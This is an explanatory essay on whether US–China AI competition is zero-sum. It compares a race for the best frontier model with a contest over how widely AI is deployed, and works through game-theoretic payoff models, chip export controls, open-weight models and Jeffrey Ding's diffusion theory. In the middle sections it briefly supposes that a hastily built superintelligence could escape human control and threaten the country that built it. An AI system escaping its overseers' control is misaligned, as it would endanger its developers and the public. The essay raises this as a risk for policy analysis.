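# Is AI competition between great powers zero-sum if advantage comes from deployment?

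## What zero-sum, frontier and deployment mean here

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials in particular describe the competition between them as a race. In the usual version, the country that builds the most advanced model wins and the other loses. Other observers think the advantage goes to the country that does most to put AI to work, in its own firms and public services or in foreign markets. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Munga (2026) writes that Washington defines winning as "building the most advanced model", while a separate "race to deployment" determines whose models the world uses. Models that anyone can download, the best of them now mostly Chinese, have intensified the disagreement, because a country can use AI widely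 without building the best model, or any model.

People in this dispute tend to conflate two questions. One is whether advantage comes from having the best model or from using AI most widely. The other is whether one country's gain is the other's loss. All four combinations of answers are possible, so a race for the best model need not have a loser, and wide use need not be good for everyone.

President Trump treated having the best AI technology as a contest that a rival must lose when he launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in scientific research. His executive order of 24 November 2025, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, places the United States in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI development. Only one country can be dominant at a time, so whatever brings the United States closer to dominance pushes China further from it.

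Competition can also be non-zero-sum when having the best model matters most. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, as a trust dilemma. This is a game with two stable outcomes, in which either both states cooperate or both race. Each state prefers the cooperative outcome if it can trust the other to cooperate too, so the two can do well or badly together.

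Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, described a rivalry over use in testimony to the US Senate in 2025. According to Munga, Smith said that America must win a "diffusion race" as well as an innovation race, and that the country whose technology the world adopts most broadly will win it. Market shares add up to 100 per cent, so if the prize is the largest share, each customer who switches to one country's models reduces another supplier's share.

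Wide use can also leave both countries better off. Munga notes that even developers in Silicon Valley have turned to Chinese downloadable models. An American company that builds a product on one of them increases the use of AI in the American economy, and the Chinese developer gains an adopter without giving up its own copy.

Whether a contest is zero-sum depends partly on what each side counts as a gain. In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a multilingual language model, built it on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, but they need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech as well as text. Google gained what Alibaba lost if the gain is counted in projects won. But it is hard to find a loser when the gain is what the developer was able to build.

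### A payoff for rivalry

In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a "payoff" is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for one player. A contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, so the gains and losses add up to zero. It is positive-sum if the two sides together can end up better off than they began, and negative-sum if together they can end up worse off.

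Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a payoff that suits rival states. Most of their paper concerns the cost of checking the work of AI agents, but a short passage on geopolitics considers two competing economies that each want security. Each economy's payoff, U, is its own AI capability, m, minus ψ (the Greek letter psi) times its rival's:

U₁ = m₁ − ψm₂

U₂ = m₂ − ψm₁

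Catalini and colleagues call ψ the "rivalry coefficient". It stands for how much a state minds its rival's strength. A state with ψ = 0 would care only about its own capability, and a state with ψ = 1 cares only about the gap between the two. Adding the payoffs shows what ψ does to the contest as a whole:

U₁ + U₂ = (m₁ − ψm₂) + (m₂ − ψm₁) = (1 − ψ)(m₁ + m₂)

When ψ is exactly 1, the total is zero whatever the two capabilities are. As capabilities rise, the total rises if ψ is below 1 and falls if ψ is above 1.

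Suppose that two states have capabilities of 10 and 6, and that both then rise by 5, to 15 and 11. With ψ = 1, the stronger state's payoff is 10 − 6 = 4 before the rise and 15 − 11 = 4 after it. Nothing has changed for either side. Other values of ψ give different results from the same progress:

| ψ | Payoffs before (capabilities 10 and 6) | Payoffs after (capabilities 15 and 11) | Total before and after |
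|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 and 1 | 9.5 and 3.5 | 8, then 13 |
| 1 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 0, then 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 and −9 | −1.5 and −11.5 | −8, then −13 |

The technology is the same in every row, and only the states' attitude to each other differs. Measurements of AI progress alone therefore cannot show whether the competition is zero-sum.

A positive-sum contest can still leave one side worse off. If ψ is again 0.5, but the stronger state gains 12 while the weaker gains 5, the total payoff rises by 8.5, yet the weaker state's payoff falls by 1, because 5 − (0.5 × 12) = −1. A state loses whenever its gain is smaller than ψ times its rival's. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival rather than how much it gains in itself.

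States still have a reason to compete when ψ is low, because a state's own capability counts in full whatever the value of ψ. A state that pauses alone therefore gives something up, so Catalini and colleagues treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing although both would do better if neither did.

Catalini and colleagues apply the formula to the capability of AI systems. It can also cover gains from use if m stands for what a country gets out of AI, such as higher output or better public services. The arithmetic stays the same, but a single ψ may not fit every kind of gain. A government might mind a great deal if a rival gets better missiles but hardly at all if it gets better hospitals. Military AI could then be negative-sum and medical AI positive-sum between the same two countries. The payoff also measures security, not ordinary welfare, so with ψ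 = 1, people in both countries could become much richer without either state's payoff changing.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theory benchmark for AI safety risks, also distinguishes kinds of AI competition. It matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with the game of Chicken, the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt, and standard-setting with coordination games. In standard-setting, each country may prefer its own standard, but both do badly if they fail to agree on one. None of these games is zero-sum, since each has an outcome that both players would rather avoid.

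It is also unclear whether ψ stays fixed. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed one Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. American officials treated the Nvidia chips behind it as a chokepoint that leaked, while Chinese state media treated them as proof that a blockade had failed. Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as evidence of the race. If they are right, governments partly create the rivalry they describe. But the study covers what people wrote in the months after a single release, so it is better evidence about rhetoric than about how much either government minds the other's strength.

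### Models and who can run them

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a design for using them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers using large amounts of data and computing power. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer trains a given version once, but every request requires inference, so a widely used model keeps needing computing power long after training ends.

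A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model can leave the frontier without getting any worse if others pass it. The lag is the time between a leading model reaching a score on some test and a given follower reaching the same score. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, can shorten the lag. Catalini and colleagues list distillation among the ways determined adversaries already gain access to frontier capabilities that companies try to keep closed.

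Models differ in who controls them. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves, and users reach it through an app or a paid interface. The developer can change the price, limit how far customers adapt the model, or cut a customer off. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are the best-known Chinese families. Munga writes that users of open-weight models also get the full training data, but developers usually keep the data to themselves. The developer of an open-source model also publishes the code and enough information about the training data for others to study how the model was made and even rebuild it. Munga's example is OLMo, from the American institute Ai2.

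Many people use "open-source" for both kinds. Moonshot's latest large model, Kimi K3, is an example. Moonshot promised "open weights" on its download page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), but "open-source" appears in the title of Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and in a Moonshot press release quoted by Fortune (2026). The programmer Simon Willison explains that, under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

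K3 also shows why control over inference matters. Three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. If K3 had been a closed model, that shortage would have capped its use. Once the weights were out, other companies could run K3 on their own machines, and Willison found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Anyone can download K3, but few individuals can run it, because its files take up 1.56 terabytes and a model of that size needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

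### Deployment and diffusion

Deployment means putting AI systems to work in firms, public services, armed forces or products. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or across borders. A hospital deploys AI when it installs a system for reading scans, and the technology diffuses as other hospitals, and then hospitals in other countries, do the same. People who expect advantage to come from using AI often class it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, keeps improving and is useful in most sectors.

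"Widest use" can mean that a country uses a lot of AI, whoever made it, or that it supplies the AI others use. When the Ugandan developer built Sunflower on Qwen, Uganda gained the service and China gained the foreign user. A country could do well on one measure and badly on the other, and evidence that one brings power is little evidence that the other does.

It can also be hard to say whose technology is spreading, because an AI service depends on a stack of layers, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) uses "full-stack" for export packages that combine hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity measures and applications for sectors such as healthcare and agriculture. The layers can come from different countries. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, American chips with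 reduced specifications for sale in China, and Liu and Widder found Chinese engineers noting that the company still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. The spread of a Chinese model can therefore bring business to an American chipmaker, which makes a simple tally of national wins and losses unreliable.

### Events from 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, which performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, said that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which also called for exporting the American AI stack to partners.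 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight language model. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). The order applied the new term to whatever US law already defined as AI, so the term here does not refer to the far-beyond-human systems that *The Manhattan Trap* is about (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). It also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. In early December some federal agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

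## The case that the most advanced model decides, and the reply that racing harms both

People who want to win a race for the most advanced model usually think that AI systems will at some point do AI research well enough to speed up their own improvement, and that whoever gets there first will pull away. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a policy group, made this case to the US House select committee on China in April 2026. Alperovitch (2026) wrote in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* that the first country to cross the threshold will enjoy a "compounding advantage that may never be closed".

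Heads of AI companies have also talked about outpacing rivals. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic was blunter in 2024, when he called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*).

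These remarks leave out most of the steps between a better model and victory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang, sets out those steps in detail. All three nevertheless think that racing for such a victory would be a mistake.

### From a small lead to a decisive one

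The argument begins with the automation of AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research that AI systems carry out without people, whereas today AI assists human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which in theory would equal a million researchers. They then assume a much smaller overall speed-up of ten times, which would still fit ten years of progress into one.

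Some evidence supports this step. AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues describe this as arguably an early stage of the process. Full automation is an extrapolation from that evidence, and nobody yet knows how soon improvements would level off.

Next, a small lead has to grow into a large one. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, roughly the gap that Mahmood (2026) reported to the same committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. If the leader's research then runs ten times as fast, it makes 70 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the follower crosses the same threshold, and the gap in capability becomes ten times as large. But if the follower then speeds up just as much, it reaches the leader's position of that moment in another seven months, so the lag in time is still seven months.

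So faster research produces a lasting lead only if the leader uses the months when the gap is wide to stop the follower, or if something, such as a shortage of chips, keeps the follower from repeating the leader's path. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a lead could last "for years—or indefinitely", but that depends on one of these conditions.

The leader also has to turn its better AI into power. On the economic side, Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to replace skilled workers, which would in effect let a country turn capital into labour. A country's strength would then depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. This part of the argument depends as much on use as on the model, because AI agents produce nothing unless firms employ them.

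They distinguish two degrees of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly", it could escape nuclear retaliation altogether and so decide its rival's fate. It might do this by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher its rival has, or by building a missile defence that works.

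All of this is assumption, since no state has such weapons and some scholars doubt that AI could supply them. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues, who report Fearon's view, add that other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

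*The Manhattan Trap* sets out two conditions for a lead in AI to bring a decisive military advantage. Capability must leap suddenly, because if progress is gradual, other states can build their own systems and keep up. The new system must also break nuclear deterrence. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the state that leads in development would not necessarily gain that advantage, and a state might gain more from using AI widely than from developing it first.

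If every step holds, the contest is close to zero-sum. Security from a rival is relative, and the power a state gains by being able to disarm its rival is power the rival loses. The loser might still get new medicines or cheaper goods from the winner's technology, but a government that expects to be at another's mercy will probably give those gains little weight.

### Chip controls and closed models

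People who reason this way focus on chips. In the example with the seven-month lead, the follower catches up only if it can accelerate as the leader did, which takes computing power. Alperovitch calls computing power the binding constraint on both countries, ahead of talent, data and money. He quotes DeepSeek's founder, who said the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been funding. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese entities together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

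Alperovitch therefore wants the United States to deny licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China, and to stop China from buying the equipment to make its own. He compares selling China such chips to selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. He also asks for rules to keep Chinese companies from renting the same computing power abroad.

There is good evidence that computing power matters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. US prosecutors also allege that one scheme diverted servers worth about $2.5 billion to China, which suggests that Chinese buyers badly want American chips. But this evidence doesn't show that a country with fewer chips would fall behind for good.

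Anyone who expects the best model to decide the contest will want American developers to keep their models closed and guard the weights well. Someone who steals a model's weights gets its full abilities without paying to train it, as Mahmood told the committee, and can adapt it for military use or surveillance. A company that publishes its weights gives a rival the same thing for free.

Hendrycks and colleagues support similar measures, but mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states. They consider it implausible to keep weights secret from a superpower. The attempt could take years, and it would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They also suggest that the United States encourage China to track its own chips, much as it helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.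 Such tracking would benefit both countries, whereas a ban on selling chips to China is meant to hold China back.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

One reply accepts that the stakes are this high and denies that racing serves either side. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with nuclear weapons. Building them costs a country 1. A country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival, but if both build them, each pays the cost and takes nothing. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell:

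| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 1 rather than 0 if B holds back, and −1 rather than −2 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and end up at −1, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. The transfer of 2 from one country to the other is zero-sum, but the cost of building makes the whole contest negative-sum.

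Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build a model of this kind in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a normal pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, but the other still benefits because it can adopt the technology later.

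Both countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of rushing. When the risks look larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement between them becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same information and see the same risks, which makes agreement look easier than it would be between Washington and Beijing.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

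The LessWrong post disputes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma at all, because an AI that escapes human control would harm its builder too. Let V be the value of winning, D the harm that each side suffers in a catastrophe, and q the probability that the winner's AI causes one. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. A country that builds alone can expect:

(1 − q)V − qD

Building alone beats mutual restraint only if this is above zero, which requires q to be below V/(V + D). That threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. When the risk is above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma, and each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

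The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because it compares only two outcomes, one country winning alone and nobody building. Fear of losing still matters in practice, because the worse a loss would be, the surer a country has to be that its rival will hold back before it will do the same.

The result depends entirely on how leaders compare V with D. One reader of the post objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning so highly that they would race at risks most of the public would find appalling.

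*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Each of two states chooses to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause until it can proceed with full safety. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. A pause slows a state's programme without ending it, and one of the two states eventually develops ASI even if both pause.

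In any safe outcome, the two states' payoffs add up to 2 − W, whoever wins. The racers are therefore right that one state's gain from winning is the other's loss. The race can be negative-sum only because of the possible catastrophe, in which both states lose C.

A state pauses when C is high enough, and how high depends on what its rival does:

- If the rival pauses: C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1
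- If the rival races: C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

P is the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. The safety level under racing, s, is 0.85. B is the head start that racing gives over a rival that pauses, and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build ASI. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

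| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If the harm is more than 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between those thresholds, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (Trust). A smaller prize for the winner, or more doubt about whether ASI is possible, makes pausing more attractive.

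Unequal states behave differently. Suppose that W is 1 and σ is 0.1, and that one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, this frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, because it has little reason to take the risk of racing when it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. It counts against the hope that a comfortable American lead would make an agreement easier, because in this case the lead makes the follower reckless.

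Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent figure based on expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. They also concede that their model has only two players, who choose once, and that it stops when one side develops ASI, although the other side might well continue and later lose control of its own system.

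They argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and new national safety institutes. Most of the government action they list dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration took office. It shows that concern spread quickly, but it is weak evidence about what an American or Chinese leader would now be willing to give up.

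Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also considers risks that accumulate during the race, including misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and loss of control. These too could create conditions for cooperation, so the case for restraint does not have to depend on a single catastrophe at the end.

### War, loss of control and what the winner would win

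*The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion without assigning probabilities. It grants the two main assumptions behind racing, that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, and examines what would follow.

War is the earliest danger. If a government believes that its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, it has a reason to attack the rival's data centres while it still can. The leader could avoid this if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then the two would not be racing. It could try to work in secret, but projects of this size would be hard to hide. Or the race could be so close that the rival still hoped to win, but then the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage would not solve the problem either, because the rival would keep up if its spies could steal the leader's work and would have more reason to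 attack if they could not.

Suppose the leader gets through all this and builds ASI. The sudden leap that would give it a decisive advantage is also when control is hardest, because safety methods would have to work on systems far more capable than any researchers had tested them on. A system that could overpower any army would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control.

Even a state that kept control of its AI system might not like the result. The few people who ran the system, whether in a company or a security agency, would hold the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American government that raced to protect democracy from China could end up destroying democracy at home.

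Rendall and colleagues name three risks, two of which are familiar from earlier arms races. The United States could lose the race it had started. The race could also lead to war, because it would push states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and leave each side unsure how strong the other was. AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. The most likely place for such a war is Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

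The third risk, a new one, is that people lose control of AI. A race leaves less time for safety research and gives each side reason to keep its findings secret. Some participants will take risks that others would refuse, and the least careful one can decide the outcome for everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first atomic test to show how far standards could slip. Some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. They suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more if the alternative was to fall behind.

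The same logic applies to domestic rules. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that it would make the United States lose ground to its competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that giving up regulation does not make a country more secure. If the rival drops its own rules in response, neither country gains on the other, and both use systems that have been checked less carefully.

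These arguments differ in strength. The danger of war follows fairly directly from the racers' own premises, so it should trouble anyone who holds them. But Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would attack. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear-armed state would hesitate to bomb another over what looks like harmless research. Loss of control depends on an unsettled technical question. *The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely loss of control is, claiming only that the risk is much higher if ASI would bring a decisive advantage.

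### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues share many of these fears but have little faith in a voluntary halt. They expect states to restrain each other through threats. If one state tries to gain an AI monopoly, its rivals will sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none can count on finishing. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other.

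Sabotage could start quietly, with spies who tamper with training data or hackers who make a training run fail in ways that look like ordinary bugs. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually to missile strikes. Defence would be difficult, because an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to spies and hackers.

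Both sides would need to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only runs everyday AI services. Otherwise a state might destroy part of its rival's ordinary economy by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections, which each side would have a reason to accept because of the threat of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that the threat would work, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and an attack on a data centre could start a nuclear war.

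If deterrence worked, being first would no longer justify the effort, and states would compete over other things. Hendrycks and colleagues name drone production and domestic chip manufacturing, and they expect successful adoption of AI to be a determining factor in national strength. They give the fullest account of how a frontier model could bring decisive power, yet they advise governments not to centre their strategy on a race for it.

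### Why some would race anyway

People who still favour racing answer that none of this helps if the other side keeps racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who writes that "there is no pause button" and that a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a treaty without verification to be "toothless". Each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work, especially because armed forces want some of the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause.

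An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows why this can be rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of ASI if the United States builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they fear Chinese ASI as much as loss of control, they will build it. In this example, an agreement would have to bring the chance of Chinese cheating below 10 per cent, but would not have to make cheating impossible.

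*The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic that states could detect a superintelligence project. Arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and inspectors would see too many secrets. But with current methods, a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can spot without inspectors going inside. This argument may not hold for long, because there will be less to see if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run.

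China may not yet be racing for superintelligence, which is a separate matter from whether it would refuse to stop. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, given at the hearing where Alperovitch spoke, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI, not to achieve AGI. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke an actual one.

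There is evidence on the other side. According to Mahmood, the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment says the Chinese Communist Party wants world dominance in AI by 2030. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. But dominance in AI could mean several things, and one company's plan is not government policy.

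Some advocates of racing also see a lead as the best protection against catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could spend part of its lead on safety and then negotiate from strength. This plan would address much of the worry about haste if a government that had raced ahead was then willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would be willing to do so, and note that the plan also relies on China not attacking in the meantime.

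Advocates of racing would have to show that a lead in automated research lasts long enough to become military superiority, and that a nuclear-armed rival could not prevent this by copying the work, sabotaging it or going to war. They would also need good reason to think people could control a system built in a hurry. Nobody has yet shown any of this. Evidence that AI speeds up research supports only the first step of the argument.

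The case for restraint is also incomplete. Its advocates need a way to detect secret projects even as training methods change, and evidence that leaders in both capitals fear a catastrophe enough to give up the chance of winning. If the risk of catastrophe turned out to be very small, their models would favor racing too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the contest over who wins would then be zero-sum.

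## The case that wide use of a technology decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of AI competition. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) and an article published the same year in *International Studies Quarterly*, he examines how past industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the great powers. He concludes that the countries that spread new technologies most widely through their economies came out ahead, whether or not they had invented them. If AI follows this pattern, having the best model will matter less than whether small businesses in Iowa, or in the inland Chinese province of Qinghai, can use a good one.

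In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a paper for the RAND think tank, Ding proposes thinking of AI competition as a "diffusion marathon". He explained in South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that this marathon lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line. People in national security circles, by contrast, often picture a sprint to AGI that will be over within a few years.

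Ding argues that wide adoption of a technology raises productivity, and that a country whose productivity rises faster outgrows its rivals. He concentrates on economic growth because he thinks it brings the other kinds of power with it. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he calls economic power "the most fungible aspect of power". A government can turn it into military strength, and other countries admire a state that keeps growing.

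### Leading sectors or the whole economy

Ding's opponents hold what scholars call leading-sector theory. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, sums it up as the view that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as textiles in the First Industrial Revolution or chemicals in the Second. The two theories differ at each step:

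| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When a technology matters most | Early, while the new industry is growing fast | Decades later, once many industries have adapted to it |
| Phase that brings the advantage | Innovation | Diffusion |
| Where the growth comes from | A few new industries | Almost every industry |
| Institutions that help | Leading research centres, star inventors, barriers to leaks | Broad engineering education, common standards, links between universities and firms |

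Ding's theory applies only to general-purpose technologies, which depend on other inventions to pay off. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he contrasts these with electric vehicles. AI is changing the electric vehicle industry, for example by predicting when parts will need maintenance, but the reverse isn't true. China's lead in making electric vehicles could therefore matter a great deal for transport and the climate without deciding who has the stronger economy.

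The benefits take so long because the technology depends on other inventions. Electrification raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, an early generator, because factories had to reorganise and engineers had to develop things like steam turbines. In the meantime other countries learn about the technology, and Ding doubts that any one nation could monopolise all the innovations in something as basic as electricity or computing. By the time the technology raises productivity, most serious competitors have access to it, and they differ mainly in how many of their firms can use it.

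Wide use of a technology depends on what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers who can work with it. These systems also standardise what engineers know, which helps the makers of a technology and the industries that use it to work together. In the First Industrial Revolution they included mechanics' institutes that held lectures at night, and in the Third they included computer science degrees.

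In a 2026 interview for the bank UBS, Ding described the kind of AI engineer he has in mind as a developer who can take an open model, train it further on data from a particular industry, and build a prototype of a tool that fits into a company's work. He cares more about how many of these engineers a country has than about how brilliant the best of them are. He also looks at how well a country spreads their knowledge, and gives the example of Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which carry engineering knowledge from research into ordinary industry. Inside a firm, the equivalent might be common rules for storing data, or a shared test for choosing which model to use for a task.

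### Evidence from three industrial revolutions

Ding's main evidence comes from historical case studies, in which he asks whether each theory can explain who pulled ahead and how. He also considers other explanations, such as foreign threats and differences between national forms of capitalism.

The first case is Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century. Leading-sector accounts stress textiles and steam engines, whereas Ding stresses the spread of machinery and factory production across many trades. British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. But Britain led in both invention and use, so both theories would predict its success, and this case helps least in choosing between them.

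The period from 1870 to 1914 shows more clearly that a country can lead in invention without leading in use. Germany had celebrated scientists and a chemical industry that made major breakthroughs. The United States had machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and used them in almost every branch of industry to make interchangeable parts. It also applied basic chemical processes across many industries. The American economy grew faster than Britain's or Germany's over the period, which counts against the view that the leader in a prestigious new industry will pull ahead economically.

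In the 1980s many commentators expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Instead, its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding's strongest evidence is that Japan's total factor productivity (the output it got from a given amount of labour and capital) grew about as fast as America's in industries that produced information technology. It grew far more slowly in industries that used the technology intensively, so those industries gained less from it than America's did.

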